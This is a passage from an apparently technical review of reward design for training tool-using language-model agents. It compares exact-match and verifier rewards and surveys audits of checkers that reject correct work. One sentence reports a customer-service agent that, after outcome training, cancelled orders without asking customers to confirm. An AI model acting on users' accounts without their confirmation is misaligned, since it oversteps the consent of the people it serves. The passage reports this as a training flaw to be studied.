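- The model also practises reproducing tool calls from earlier attempts that ended in a correct answer.

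For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.61 points over ordinary GRPO. It also raised the score on a set of programming problems graded by unit tests from 41.98 to 53.70. But the first correction protects tool use in general, treating good and bad calls in the same failed attempt identically.

Outcome rewards also make the opposite error by giving full credit to bad steps in successful episodes. *CriticSearch* (2025) attributes training collapses in search agents to this undeserved credit, and reports that scoring each search separately reduced the problem. Tan and colleagues noticed that, after outcome training, their customer service agent would cancel orders without asking the customer to confirm. If the cancellation happens to be right, the agent gets the same reward whether or not it asked.

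### Assigning credit to individual steps

A language model can review a finished episode and assign credit to individual steps. Tan and colleagues used one to score each turn 1, 0 or −1, with at most one −1 per episode. They combined these scores with the outcome reward and added mathematics problems to the training. Together, these changes raised success on τ-bench by more than 6% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

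*Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes more account of what the agent could have known. If an agent selects the wrong item and then checks its stock, the judge penalizes the selection but not the stock check, which is wrong only because the selection was. If a tool's output then reveals the mistake and the agent carries on, the judge counts that as a missed correction. The judge gives credit for repairing the mistake, but never more than a fixed fraction of the penalty for making it, so that the agent doesn't raise its score by creating problems to fix.

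Their method scored highest on five of six tool-use benchmarks at both 4 and 8 billion parameters. At 8 billion, it led the next-best model by 0.4 to 5.6 points on those five. The rival models came from other projects, so differences in training data may explain some of the gap.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, measure progress with a simulator instead of a judge. Their agent controls a simulated power grid in which some lines are already overloaded, and fixing the problem takes several actions. Before applying an action, the program tries it on a copy of the grid. It accepts the action if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload gets noticeably worse. During training, an accepted action that leaves some lines overloaded earns a reward with three parts. For a single type of overload, it works like this:

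- Add 0.6 times the share of the total overload that the action removed by clearing lines completely.
- Add 0.3 times the share that it removed from lines that are still overloaded.
- Subtract 0.3 times the largest proportional increase on any line that is still overloaded, up to a maximum of 0.3.

Suppose two lines each have an overload of 10. An action that clears one and reduces the other to 8 scores 0.6 × 10/20 + 0.3 × 2/20, or 0.33. An action that reduces both to 5 scores 0.3 × 10/20, or 0.15. Counting only cleared lines would give the second action zero, although it halves the total overload. The calculation doesn't use a demonstration, so any action that reduces the overload can earn credit.

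Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the nine hardest scenarios, then tested it without the program that blocks bad actions.

| Training reward | Share of episodes in which the grid recovered |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 77.8% |
| Full measure of progress | 84.4% |
| Verdict only (solved, progress or rejected) | 73.3% |
| Number of lines cleared | 66.7% |

Only the version trained with the full measure did better than the untrained model. The percentages are consistent with 45 test episodes, so the improvement would be three episodes. A separate test on 15 new scenarios gives stronger support, with 14 recoveries against 9 for the untrained model. All three trained versions received step rewards, so the table compares ways of measuring progress and doesn't establish that step rewards work better than an outcome reward.

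The method also needs a simulator that the trainer can copy and a state that shows progress. A power grid has both, and each check takes at most 30 milliseconds. The method is harder to apply to customer service. In the jacket example, finding the account, opening the order and checking the stock don't change the database, so a reward for state changes would give them no credit. The rule against making anything worse could also reject a necessary step that makes something worse temporarily. This seems to matter little in the grid, because an audit of 689 scenarios with two types of violation found a safe sequence of actions for every one.

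### How exact matching returns at the end

An outcome check lets the agent choose its own actions, but it still needs a standard for the result. If that standard is a single recorded answer or list of calls, the trainer is again matching against a demonstration.

Tan and colleagues used a reward program that checks only calls that change the database, so the agent can look things up in any way. The program gives 1 if the arguments match the annotated calls completely. But if the annotation changes two items with one call and the agent uses two, the program could reject the agent's calls even though they leave the database exactly as the customer wanted. Tan and colleagues also dropped τ-bench's check on what the agent tells the customer, because it was too sensitive to phrasing.

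Comparing final databases avoids that problem but can still reject a correct action when a request has more than one acceptable outcome. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of how to build harder agent benchmarks, explains that τ-bench's goal state comes from a reference sequence of calls. If a customer asks for any morning flight and two are available, a goal state with one of them booked makes booking the other count as a failure. τ-bench avoids such cases because its designers wrote each request to have a single correct outcome, as *MUA-RL* (2025) notes. Real customers are less precise. *StateForge* leaves tasks with several acceptable outcomes to future work.

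Some developers deliberately bring matching back. *EnvFactory* (2026) observes that neither a reference trajectory nor the final database is always enough to determine whether an agent used its tools correctly. Its reward therefore adds a score for agreement with the reference calls to a check on the database, and subtracts a penalty for long sequences. Combining them may help when a task only asks for information and leaves the database unchanged, but it again scores the reference route higher than an equally good one.

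Search agents depend on their reference answers in the same way, and a flexible judge can't help if the reference is wrong. When Wan and colleagues asked a strong language model to remove poor questions and incorrect reference answers, it discarded 62% of their original training set and 39% of a newer one.

A false rejection at the end of an episode also does more damage than one at a single step. If the agent completes the task in ten good steps but the check rejects the result, GRPO gives all ten steps a negative advantage whenever another attempt in the group passes.

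## What each reward teaches the model

Exact match and a verifier-based reward may lead to different behaviour in the end, depending on how strongly the KL penalty limits how far the model can change and on whether the model must act in situations that the recordings don't cover. If the behaviour is the same, the choice between them only affects the resources needed for training.

### One group, scored twice

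Take the file-listing task again, and suppose the model types the expert's command, `ls -R /dirpath`, 10% of the time. It uses the acceptable alternatives `find /dirpath -print` and `tree /dirpath` 30% and 20% of the time, and the wrong command, `ls -r /dirpath`, the other 40%. A typical group of eight samples then contains one match, four acceptable alternatives and three wrong commands. GRPO gives them these advantages:

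| Sampled action | Number in group | Advantage with exact match | Advantage with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's command | 1 | +2.65 | +0.77 |
| Acceptable alternative | 4 | −0.38 | +0.77 |
| Wrong command | 3 | −0.38 | −1.29 |

Exact match discourages the four good alternatives as much as the three wrong commands, so more than half of the negative signal falls on correct actions. It also discourages each wrong command less than a third as strongly as the verifier does. But it promotes the expert's command more than three times as strongly, which is an advantage if the developer wants the model to imitate the expert.

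With these probabilities, 43% of groups will contain no match, so they give no signal under exact match even if most of their actions were correct. With a perfect verifier, less than 2% of groups give no signal. The trainer can make up for empty groups by drawing more samples, so they only slow training. But even with more samples, exact match gives alternatives a negative advantage in every group that contains a match, which makes them less likely.

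### Where training would end

A theorem in *PivotRL* describes the end point of training with a reward of 1 or 0 and a KL penalty. In each state, the ideal model maximises

`E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_0)`

where `π_0` is the reference model. Let `ρ` be the total probability that the reference model gives to rewarded actions, and `q` the total that the trained model gives them. The best value of `q` is

`q = ρ e^(1/β) / (1 − ρ + ρ e^(1/β))`

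By the same theorem, training does not change the relative probabilities of any two rewarded actions, or of any two unrewarded actions. If the reference model's probabilities for `find` and `tree` are in a ratio of three to two and both actions earn the reward, the trained model keeps that ratio. No other distribution with the same `q` is closer to the reference model.

The proof splits the KL divergence into parts. Let `π⁺` be the trained model's probabilities for the rewarded actions, rescaled to add up to 1, and `π⁻` the same for the unrewarded ones. Then

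`KL(π ‖ π_0) = q KL(π⁺ ‖ π_0⁺) + (1 − q) KL(π⁻ ‖ π_0⁻) + q ln(q/ρ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ρ))`

The expected reward is simply `q`, so rearranging probability within either set adds to the penalty and earns nothing. The first two terms are therefore zero at the optimum, which means that the relative probabilities stay as they were. The rest depends only on `q`, and setting its derivative to zero gives

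`q / (1 − q) = e^(1/β) × ρ / (1 − ρ)`

In other words, training multiplies the odds of a rewarded action by `e^(1/β)`. With `β` = 0.5 the factor is about 7.4, and the four commands end up with these probabilities:

| Command | Reference model | After verifier reward | After exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -R /dirpath` (expert's) | 0.100 | 0.153 | 0.451 |
| `find /dirpath -print` | 0.300 | 0.459 | 0.183 |
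| `tree /dirpath` | 0.200 | 0.306 | 0.122 |
| `ls -r /dirpath` (wrong) | 0.400 | 0.083 | 0.244 |
| All correct commands | 0.600 | 0.917 | 0.756 |

Exact match multiplies the probabilities of `find`, `tree` and the wrong command by the same factor, 0.61. The model still improves, because the expert's command gains more than the good alternatives lose. The model always improves if the expert's action is correct, since every wrong action then becomes less likely. But the model trained on exact match makes a mistake about a quarter of the time, compared with one time in twelve for the model trained with the verifier. Further training would not close that gap, because both models are already at their optimum.

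GRPO itself ends at a somewhat different point because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a formula for how the model changes from one round to the next under 0/1 rewards, and proves that the final success rate is higher than the reference model's. "Success" in this proof means earning the reward, so with exact match the result guarantees more matches.

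### When the penalty is weak

The gap in correctness shrinks as the penalty gets weaker. These are the end points for the same four commands at different values of `β`:

| `β` | Correct, verifier | Correct, exact match | `find` or `tree`, verifier | `find` or `tree`, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 65.9% | 66.9% | 42.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 30.5% |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 83.0% | 3.2% |
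| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 83.3% | 0.02% |

At 0.1, both models are almost always right, but the one trained on exact match has almost stopped choosing the alternatives. With the common settings of 0.001 or zero and enough training, the theory predicts that the two rewards will produce models that are equally reliable in the recorded states but differ in the variety of their actions.

Losing the alternatives does little harm if the expert's action always works, but it does more if the machine lacks the expert's command or if the developer samples several attempts and keeps the best.

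The weak-penalty limit may also explain why exact match and SFT scored within about a point of each other in the *PivotRL* experiments. If a state appears only once in the recordings, SFT minimizes its loss by giving the expert's action a probability of 1, and exact match with a vanishing penalty has the same optimum. Neither run would have reached that optimum, but both were training the model toward it.

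With a verifier, the limit is the reference model with its unacceptable actions filtered out, which here leaves `ls -R`, `find` and `tree` in the ratio 1 to 3 to 2. Dymetman (2026) proves the general result for any 0/1 reward in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, but argues that real models are unlikely to reach this limit. A language model can easily learn to produce one acceptable output every time, but producing all of them in the right proportions takes coordination across many tokens. As the penalty weakens, small gains in the success rate outweigh any loss of variety.

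He demonstrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols. The checker accepts the 9 of 27 possible sequences whose first and last symbols match. The model can't represent the ideal solution, because its choice of the last symbol depends only on the middle one. With `β` at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on three sequences, and with `β` at 0.1 it put 97% on just one. Other settings of the model would have come much closer to the ideal mix, but with lower success rates. With a weak penalty, gradient descent also lost variety in a version of the model that could represent the ideal solution exactly.

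Dymetman presents the extension to full-sized language models as a qualitative prediction. If he is right, a verifier lets a model keep several good ways of doing a step but doesn't ensure that it will. With no KL penalty, the reward doesn't favor a varied model over one that always types `find`.

### Whether a verifier protects unrelated skills

*PivotRL* uses the theorem to explain why the method did so little damage to skills such as mathematics. It argues that almost any action is relevant to only one task, so most of the unrewarded actions in a given state belong to other tasks. Since training preserves the relative order of the unrewarded actions, it should leave the model's behaviour on those other tasks intact.

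The theorem can't explain an advantage of the verifier reward over exact match, because it applies to any set of rewarded actions, including a set of one. Exact match preserves the relative order of all actions except the expert's. In the example, those are three of the four commands, while the verifier reward leaves only one command unrewarded and so has no order among unrewarded commands to preserve.

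A better argument for the verifier starts from how far each reward moves the model. At `β` = 0.5, the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.26 with the verifier and 0.41 with exact match. But using the same `β` for both is not a fair comparison. Dymetman points out that the success rate a given `β` leads to depends heavily on how often the reference model already earns the reward, and here that is 60% for one reward and 10% for the other. It is fairer to compare models that are equally good at the task, which for exact match means lowering `β` to about 0.27:

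| | Verifier, `β` = 0.5 | Exact match, `β` = 0.5 | Exact match, `β` = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct commands | 91.7% | 75.6% | 91.7% |
| `KL(π ‖ π_0)` | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| `KL(π_0 ‖ π)` | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.21 |

The exact-match model has to move more than five times as far from the reference model to be right as often as the model trained with the verifier. The last row gives the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference model's actions. By that measure, exact match moves the model less at equal `β` but much further at equal success. The same split of the KL divergence shows that the ordering at equal success does not depend on these particular numbers. For a given share of correct actions, no distribution is closer to the reference model, in either direction, than the one that keeps the original proportions.

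*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that a model forgets more the further fine-tuning moves it from the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. The paper also argues that, among the many solutions to a task, reinforcement learning tends to find the one closest to the original model. Exact match removes most of that choice because it rewards only one action in each state. This would be consistent with a remark in *PivotRL*, reported without scores, that exact match preserved unrelated skills no better than SFT.

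Later evidence for the link between KL divergence and forgetting is mixed:

- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and some models that moved further forgot less.
- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task.
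- *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares equally successful models using the same split of the KL divergence, but treats the link to forgetting as an assumption.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities in one state can be set without affecting any other. Under that assumption, training on shell commands could not change the model's answers to mathematics questions, whatever the reward. Models forget because they use the same weights for both. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a penalty measured on the current task can prevent forgetting only if the new data are similar enough to the old. Terminal sessions and competition mathematics have little in common, so the small KL divergence on terminal sessions guarantees little about mathematics. A direct test of the explanation would measure unrelated skills after an exact-match run and a verifier run with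 equal task success.

### Learning from one correct answer among many

The comparison so far covers states that appear in the recordings. An agent also has to act in new states, and how well it does so depends on how much it can infer from seeing one correct action per recorded state.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a general version of this problem. A learner sees a set of questions, each paired with one of its correct answers, and must then answer new questions from the same source. Any correct answer is accepted. For an agent, the state is the question and the action is the answer. The learner never finds out whether its own answers are right.

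Their main assumption is that the learner has a finite list of candidate rules, each specifying which answers to every question are correct, and that the true rule is on the list. The expert may choose among the correct answers in any way, even inconsistently. The more usual assumption is that the expert's habits come from a small known set, which is harder to justify when there are millions of ways to write a correct solution.

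Under the assumption about rules, SFT can fail even if it achieves its aim of fitting the demonstrations as closely as possible. Suppose one candidate rule accepts only answer A to every question, a second accepts both A and B, and the first is correct. Every demonstration is an A, which both rules allow, so a model that fits the demonstrations perfectly could still follow the second rule on new questions and answer B. A real network would probably keep answering A, but the objective doesn't require it to.

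Joshi and colleagues also prove that a model can fail if it spreads its probability evenly over whatever its chosen rule accepts. Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers, a false rule accepts 100, and the only answer they share is the one the expert always gives. The false rule fits the demonstrations slightly better because it gives that answer a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/101. The model then chooses among the false rule's 100 answers and is right 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it sees.

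Their own method gives each candidate rule a weight, starting at 1. For each training question, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. It gives the answer whose supporting rules have the greatest total weight.
2. It sees the expert's answer and sets the weight of every rule that rejects that answer to 0.
3. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the expert's answer but rejects its own.

If the expert is always right, this learner makes at most `log₂|R|` mistakes, where `|R|` is the number of candidate rules. With 1,024 rules, that is at most ten mistakes. The learner picks the answer with the most support, so the weight added in step 3 can't exceed the weight removed in step 2, and the total weight never rises. The true rule's weight never drops to 0, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After `M` mistakes, that weight is `2^M`, which can't exceed the starting total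 of `|R|`.

For new questions, Joshi and colleagues convert this into a bound that holds with probability at least `1 − δ` after `m` correct demonstrations:

`shortfall in accuracy ≤ (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m`

The bound doesn't depend on how many answers are correct. A learner can therefore do well without reproducing the expert's choices, and in some cases reproducing them is impossible. For example, if every answer to every question were correct, any learner would score perfectly, but no amount of data would let it predict which answer a particular expert would give to a new question.

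The result shows what can be learned from the data, but it would be hard to turn into a training method for agents. The learner has to keep a weight for every rule, and the number of rules is enormous if they are neural networks. Joshi and colleagues count 32 bits per parameter, so even a network with a million parameters gives a `log₂|R|` of up to 32 million, and the bound gives no useful guarantee until there are many more demonstrations than that.

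Halving the error of a model trained on demonstrations takes twice as many of them if the expert is perfect, but can take four times as many if the expert makes mistakes. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable for a learner that gives one answer. If the expert picks the better of two answers only slightly more than half the time, it takes many examples to tell which is better. A learner that may submit two answers and be scored on the better one can submit both, which restores the faster rate however poor the expert is. An agent can rarely do this with its actions. For example, it can't book two flights and keep the better one.

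### What a checker adds

Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, compare demonstrations with verifier feedback, where the learner proposes an answer and finds out whether it is correct. Unlike Joshi and colleagues, they allow infinitely many candidate rules but limit how many answers to a question can be correct. They find that some problems are easy to learn with verifier feedback but impossible to learn from demonstrations alone.

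One example has three possible actions. Under all but one of the candidate rules, action 1 works in every state, and either action 2 or action 3 also works, depending on the state. Under the remaining rule, action 1 never works, while actions 2 and 3 always do. A learner with a checker tries action 1 once. If the checker accepts it, the learner can use action 1 everywhere. If not, it can use action 2 everywhere.

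Now suppose the learner has only recordings of an expert who never uses action 1. The recordings show a mixture of 2s and 3s, which fits both kinds of rule. Action 1 might never work, and a guess between 2 and 3 in a new state might be wrong. More recordings don't help, because the learner can't infer from the expert's choices in old states which of the two works in a new one.

Even when demonstrations are enough, a learner may need far more of them than checker verdicts. In the hardest problems with up to `ℓ` correct answers per question, reaching an error rate of `ε` takes a number of demonstrations that grows as `1/ε^ℓ`, while the number of verdicts grows roughly as `1/ε`. With three correct answers, halving the error could take eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many verdicts. These are worst cases, and Hanneke and colleagues note that some equally complex problems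 are no harder to learn from demonstrations. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also reports that the type of feedback changes the achievable error rate when questions arrive one at a time and no candidate rule fits perfectly.

An exact-match reward belongs with demonstrations, because a program can compute it from the recording alone. Reinforcement learning with exact match may use the recording better than SFT does, but it has no further information about which other actions would work. A verifier that runs a command and inspects the result provides that information. A verifier that only compares text more loosely than exact match, as the ones for conversation and search in *PivotRL* probably did, adds only its designer's knowledge of which differences in wording are harmless.

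## How often checkers reject correct work

A better verifier helps a developer little if a simple one rarely rejects correct work. Researchers have measured how often checkers reject correct work in several fields, mostly by auditing the checkers that score benchmarks. Developers often use the same or similar checkers to compute training rewards.

Some audits measure the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct work that a checker rejects. Others measure the share of rejections that were wrong, or the share of tasks with a faulty check. These figures can differ widely for the same checker.

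### Mathematics

To count wrongful rejections, someone normally has to read the rejected answers and judge which were correct, and that judge may also be wrong. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids the need for a judge by rewriting a reference answer using a rule that cannot change its value, such as adding a full stop or a line break after `\frac{1}{2}` (½ in the typesetting language LaTeX). The new version is equivalent to the reference, so any checker that rejects it has made a mistake. This holds even if the reference is the wrong answer to the original question, because the checker only has to compare the two answers.

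Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite, some of which deliberately change the value, to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two of the checkers are different settings of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library. The table covers only rewrites that preserve the value and that the checker claims to handle.

| Checker | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
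| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The second checker never rejected a correct answer, but it crashed or ran out of time on about one in eight. If a trainer gives a reward of 0 when that happens, the crash or timeout has the same effect on training as a rejection.

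Spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the rejections by Math-Verify's default setting, which accepts `\frac{1}{2}` but rejects `\frac{1}{2}.` However, at least half of the rewrites for each checker changed only spacing or punctuation. Xin's counts imply that the default setting would have accepted about 97% of the remaining rewrites, and the plain-expression setting about 62%. Excluding the 2,000 reference answers that Xin made up to cover rare formats also narrows the range, to between 57.5% and 88.3%.

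Models do not produce these variants in the same proportions, as Xin acknowledges, so the table does not give false-rejection rates for real models. Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a set of competition problems and accepted no wrong ones. This is within the average of 7% to 14% that they give for rule-based checkers in mathematics. The 38.5% from the TinyV project is much higher partly because it is a percentage of rejected answers rather than of correct answers.

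Tolerance can also make a checker accept wrong answers. The checker that compares answers in three stages allows a difference of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller.

### Software tests

SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to check whether an agent's fix works. The tests come from the project developers' own fix, so some of them check whether the agent solved the problem the same way as well as whether the problem is gone.

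OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks seriously flawed:

- **Tests that demand one implementation (35.5%).** In a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses a different one fails with an import error.
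- **Tests that demand unstated features (18.8%).** In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developers' change fixed three bugs. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.
- **Other problems (5.1%).**

The pylint tests reject work that is correct by any standard. The SymPy tests reject work that satisfies the description but would not have satisfied the developers. A fuller description would solve that problem without changing the tests. An agent in training gets a reward of 0 in both cases.

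OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model struggled with, and faulty tests are one reason a model struggles, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. That share is a minimum, because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks.

A faulty test can also reject some models' work more often than others'. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had added this parameter. A model without that knowledge could write an equally good fix and fail.

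OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

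These totals include tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. That was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Subtracting those tasks leaves 23% to 25% of the benchmark with faults that mainly risk rejecting correct work.

A model can pass a broken task. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the public tasks, which is possible only if a model passes at least two-fifths of the tasks the engineers called broken. Lax tests explain some of those passes, but not all. The share of broken tasks is therefore a poor guide to how many correct solutions the tests reject.

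Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, counted solutions instead. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times. A language model then judged whether each fix solved the problem.

| Benchmark | Correct fixes rejected | Wrong fixes accepted |
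|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

This is the right kind of rate, but Datacurve had a stake in the result, and any mistake by the judge counts as a mistake by the tests.

Making tests stricter can also make them reject correct work. Gupta and Joshi describe an attempt to use a language model to write new tests where the existing ones had accepted bad fixes. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting even the developers' own fix.

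### Web and desktop tasks

Checkers for web tasks usually look at the agent's final answer, the page where it stopped, or the state of the website. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT 5.5 attempt 165 such tasks under two different step limits, with and without written guidance on the procedure. Human reviewers examined every run that the automatic checker rejected. They overturned a verdict only when the site's records, screenshots or other evidence showed that the agent had met the request.

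| Setting | Accepted by the checker | Correct after review | Share of correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guidance | 49 | 58 | 15.5% |
| 15 steps, guidance | 49 | 61 | 19.7% |
| 25 steps, no guidance | 43 | 57 | 24.6% |
| 25 steps, guidance | 51 | 63 | 19.0% |

Across the four settings, the checker rejected 47 of 239 correct runs, or 19.7%. The same 47 runs make up only 10.0% of its 468 rejections, and a developer who saw only that figure could conclude that the checker is fairly reliable. The true rate may be slightly higher than 19.7%, because the reviewers did not look for runs the checker had wrongly accepted, and excluding those would lower the number of correct runs.

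The rejections also distorted a comparison between settings. By the checker's count, the agent without guidance had six fewer successes with a 25-step limit than with a 15-step limit, but after review the difference was one. Gan and colleagues attribute many of the checker's errors to strict answer formats, changes to the site that the checker missed, and runs that reached a valid result but ended in a way the checker did not expect.

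Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 rejected runs from five benchmarks. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. The reviewers concluded that 16 of the 150 runs, or 10.7%, had succeeded. Another seven had failed because the task was broken.

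| Benchmark | Rejected runs examined | Correct work among them |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 |

The 10.7% is again a share of rejections, and it is close to the 10.0% in the GPT 5.5 audit. The differences between benchmarks are harder to interpret because the samples are small. WorkArena's result of zero in 24, for example, is consistent with a true share of up to about 14%. The WorkArena checkers read specific fields in business records, which may leave an agent fewer ways to express a correct result.

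Some rejections in OSWorld occur when an agent takes a different approach to the task, which is closer to the problem with matching agent actions. XLANG, the group that created the benchmark, mentions a task that involves joining two tables but gives no instructions about their header rows, so several results are acceptable. Another task was to change the background of a code editor. The designers had marked this as impossible, but an agent could do it with an extension.

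Repairing a checker can remove some false rejections and introduce others. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) criticizes WebArena's exact string matching because it cannot handle alternative wording. *WebArena Verified*, a revision based on an audit of all 812 tasks, normalizes values before comparing them and checks the site's underlying data when a task is meant to change it. The revision reduced false rejections by about 11% for the one agent tested.

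For some tasks, however, the revised benchmark checks for a particular network request from the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that works through a site's API, so its browser never sends that request. The check can reject this agent's work even when the task is complete, because it tests the method as well as the result.

### Shell commands and database queries

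Shell commands and database queries are closer to single agent actions, and researchers can run them. One request can have many correct commands, so *NL2Bash* (2018), an early collection of shell commands with English descriptions, had three freelancers judge each translation by majority vote. Later projects have tried to automate that judgement.

For *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, researchers prepared two different commands for each of 300 requests and verified that both carried out the request. They then measured how many of the pairs each automatic method recognized as equivalent.

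| Method | Equivalent pairs missed |
|---|---|
| Scoring formula from the 2020 NLC2CMD contest | 80% |
| BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words | 61% |
| TF-IDF, which compares words and gives rare ones more weight | 54% |
| GPT-4 reads the commands without running them | 49% |
| Run both commands and compare the outputs with TF-IDF | 35% |
| Run both commands and let GPT-4 compare the outputs | 9% |

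Exact match would miss every pair of equivalent commands, since the two commands always differ. Running them and comparing the text of their outputs works better, but still misses about a third of the pairs. For example, `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both report how much disk space a folder uses, but in different units.

One method compared commands without running them, using a text embedding, which turns each command into a list of numbers meant to reflect its meaning. It missed only 12% of the equivalent pairs, but it also accepted about one in six pairs of commands that did different things. The commands in those pairs were fairly easy to tell apart, because the researchers took them from different requests. Pairs as similar as `ls -R` and `ls -r` would probably have produced more false acceptances.

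The same project found that 67 of the reference commands (30%) in an earlier set of 224 requests did not run or did not do the task. In those cases, exact match would reject a working command and reward the faulty one.

Studies of SQL, the standard language for database queries, compare matching and execution more directly. Suppose a table lists dogs and their weights. One query asks for the maximum weight, while another sorts the dogs from heaviest to lightest and returns the first weight. Both return the heaviest dog's weight unless the table is empty.

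A common method compares queries clause by clause and treats these two as different, although they return the same result when run on a test database. But running queries can also miss a real difference. If every dog in the test database is under ten, a query for the names of dogs under ten returns the same list as a query for all dogs' names.

In *ETM*, Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024) measured false rejections and false acceptances on queries written by nine models. Clause matching had false-rejection rates of up to 28.9%, and execution had false-acceptance rates of up to 23.0%. The researchers studied the queries on which the two methods disagreed and wrote rules for converting equivalent queries to a common form. Some rules apply only if the database meets a condition, such as a column having no repeated values. With these rules, the highest rates fell to 2.7% for false rejections and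 0.3% for false acceptances. These rates may be too low, because the rules came from studying the same models' queries.

*Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023) concludes that even execution-based checking cannot recognize every correct query and that human review is still important.

### The missing figure for single actions

No published study appears to report a miss rate, as PivotRL defines it, for single agent actions. The Bash experiment comes closest, but it includes only pairs of commands that differ, so a developer would also need to know how often a model's good commands differ from the recorded ones to calculate a miss rate. If, for example, 60% differed and the model's alternatives resembled those in the experiment, exact match would miss 60% of good commands, TF-IDF about 32%, and execution with GPT-4 as the judge about 5%.

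The audits of finished work cannot fill this gap. A rejected mathematics answer often has the right value in an unexpected format, so better normalisation can recover it. Normalisation cannot match an agent's search for a faulty function to an expert's decision to open a particular file, because these are different actions. Exact match on actions therefore probably rejects more good work than most of these checkers do when a task allows several approaches.

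The miss rate is probably highest for long actions such as whole bug fixes, which Wei and colleagues' model almost never reproduced exactly. It is zero when the expert's action is the only correct one.

Rates from benchmarks may also be a poor guide to training. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, whereas a model's outputs change as it learns. They also cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. Trainers often remove easy problems, so the false-rejection rate on the remaining problems could be much higher than the benchmark average.

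Training can also lower the miss rate without improving the checker. In the earlier file-listing example, 50 of every 60 correct commands initially differ from the expert's, a miss rate of 83%. After exact-match training with `β` at 0.2, the theoretical miss rate is about 3%, because the model has almost stopped using `find` and `tree`. A developer who wants to know how much correct work exact match rejects should measure the miss rate before training.

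## What false rejections do to training

A checker that rejects correct work may only slow training, which a developer can offset with more compute. Or it may change what the model learns, which longer training won't fix. The outcome depends largely on whether the rejections are random or follow a pattern.

### Random errors weaken the signal

The corrections by Cai and colleagues assume that every correct answer has the same chance of rejection, `f_rej`, and every wrong one the same chance of acceptance, `f_acc`. The average rewards are then:

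`E[r | correct] = 1 − f_rej`

`E[r | wrong] = f_acc`

`difference = 1 − f_acc − f_rej = J`

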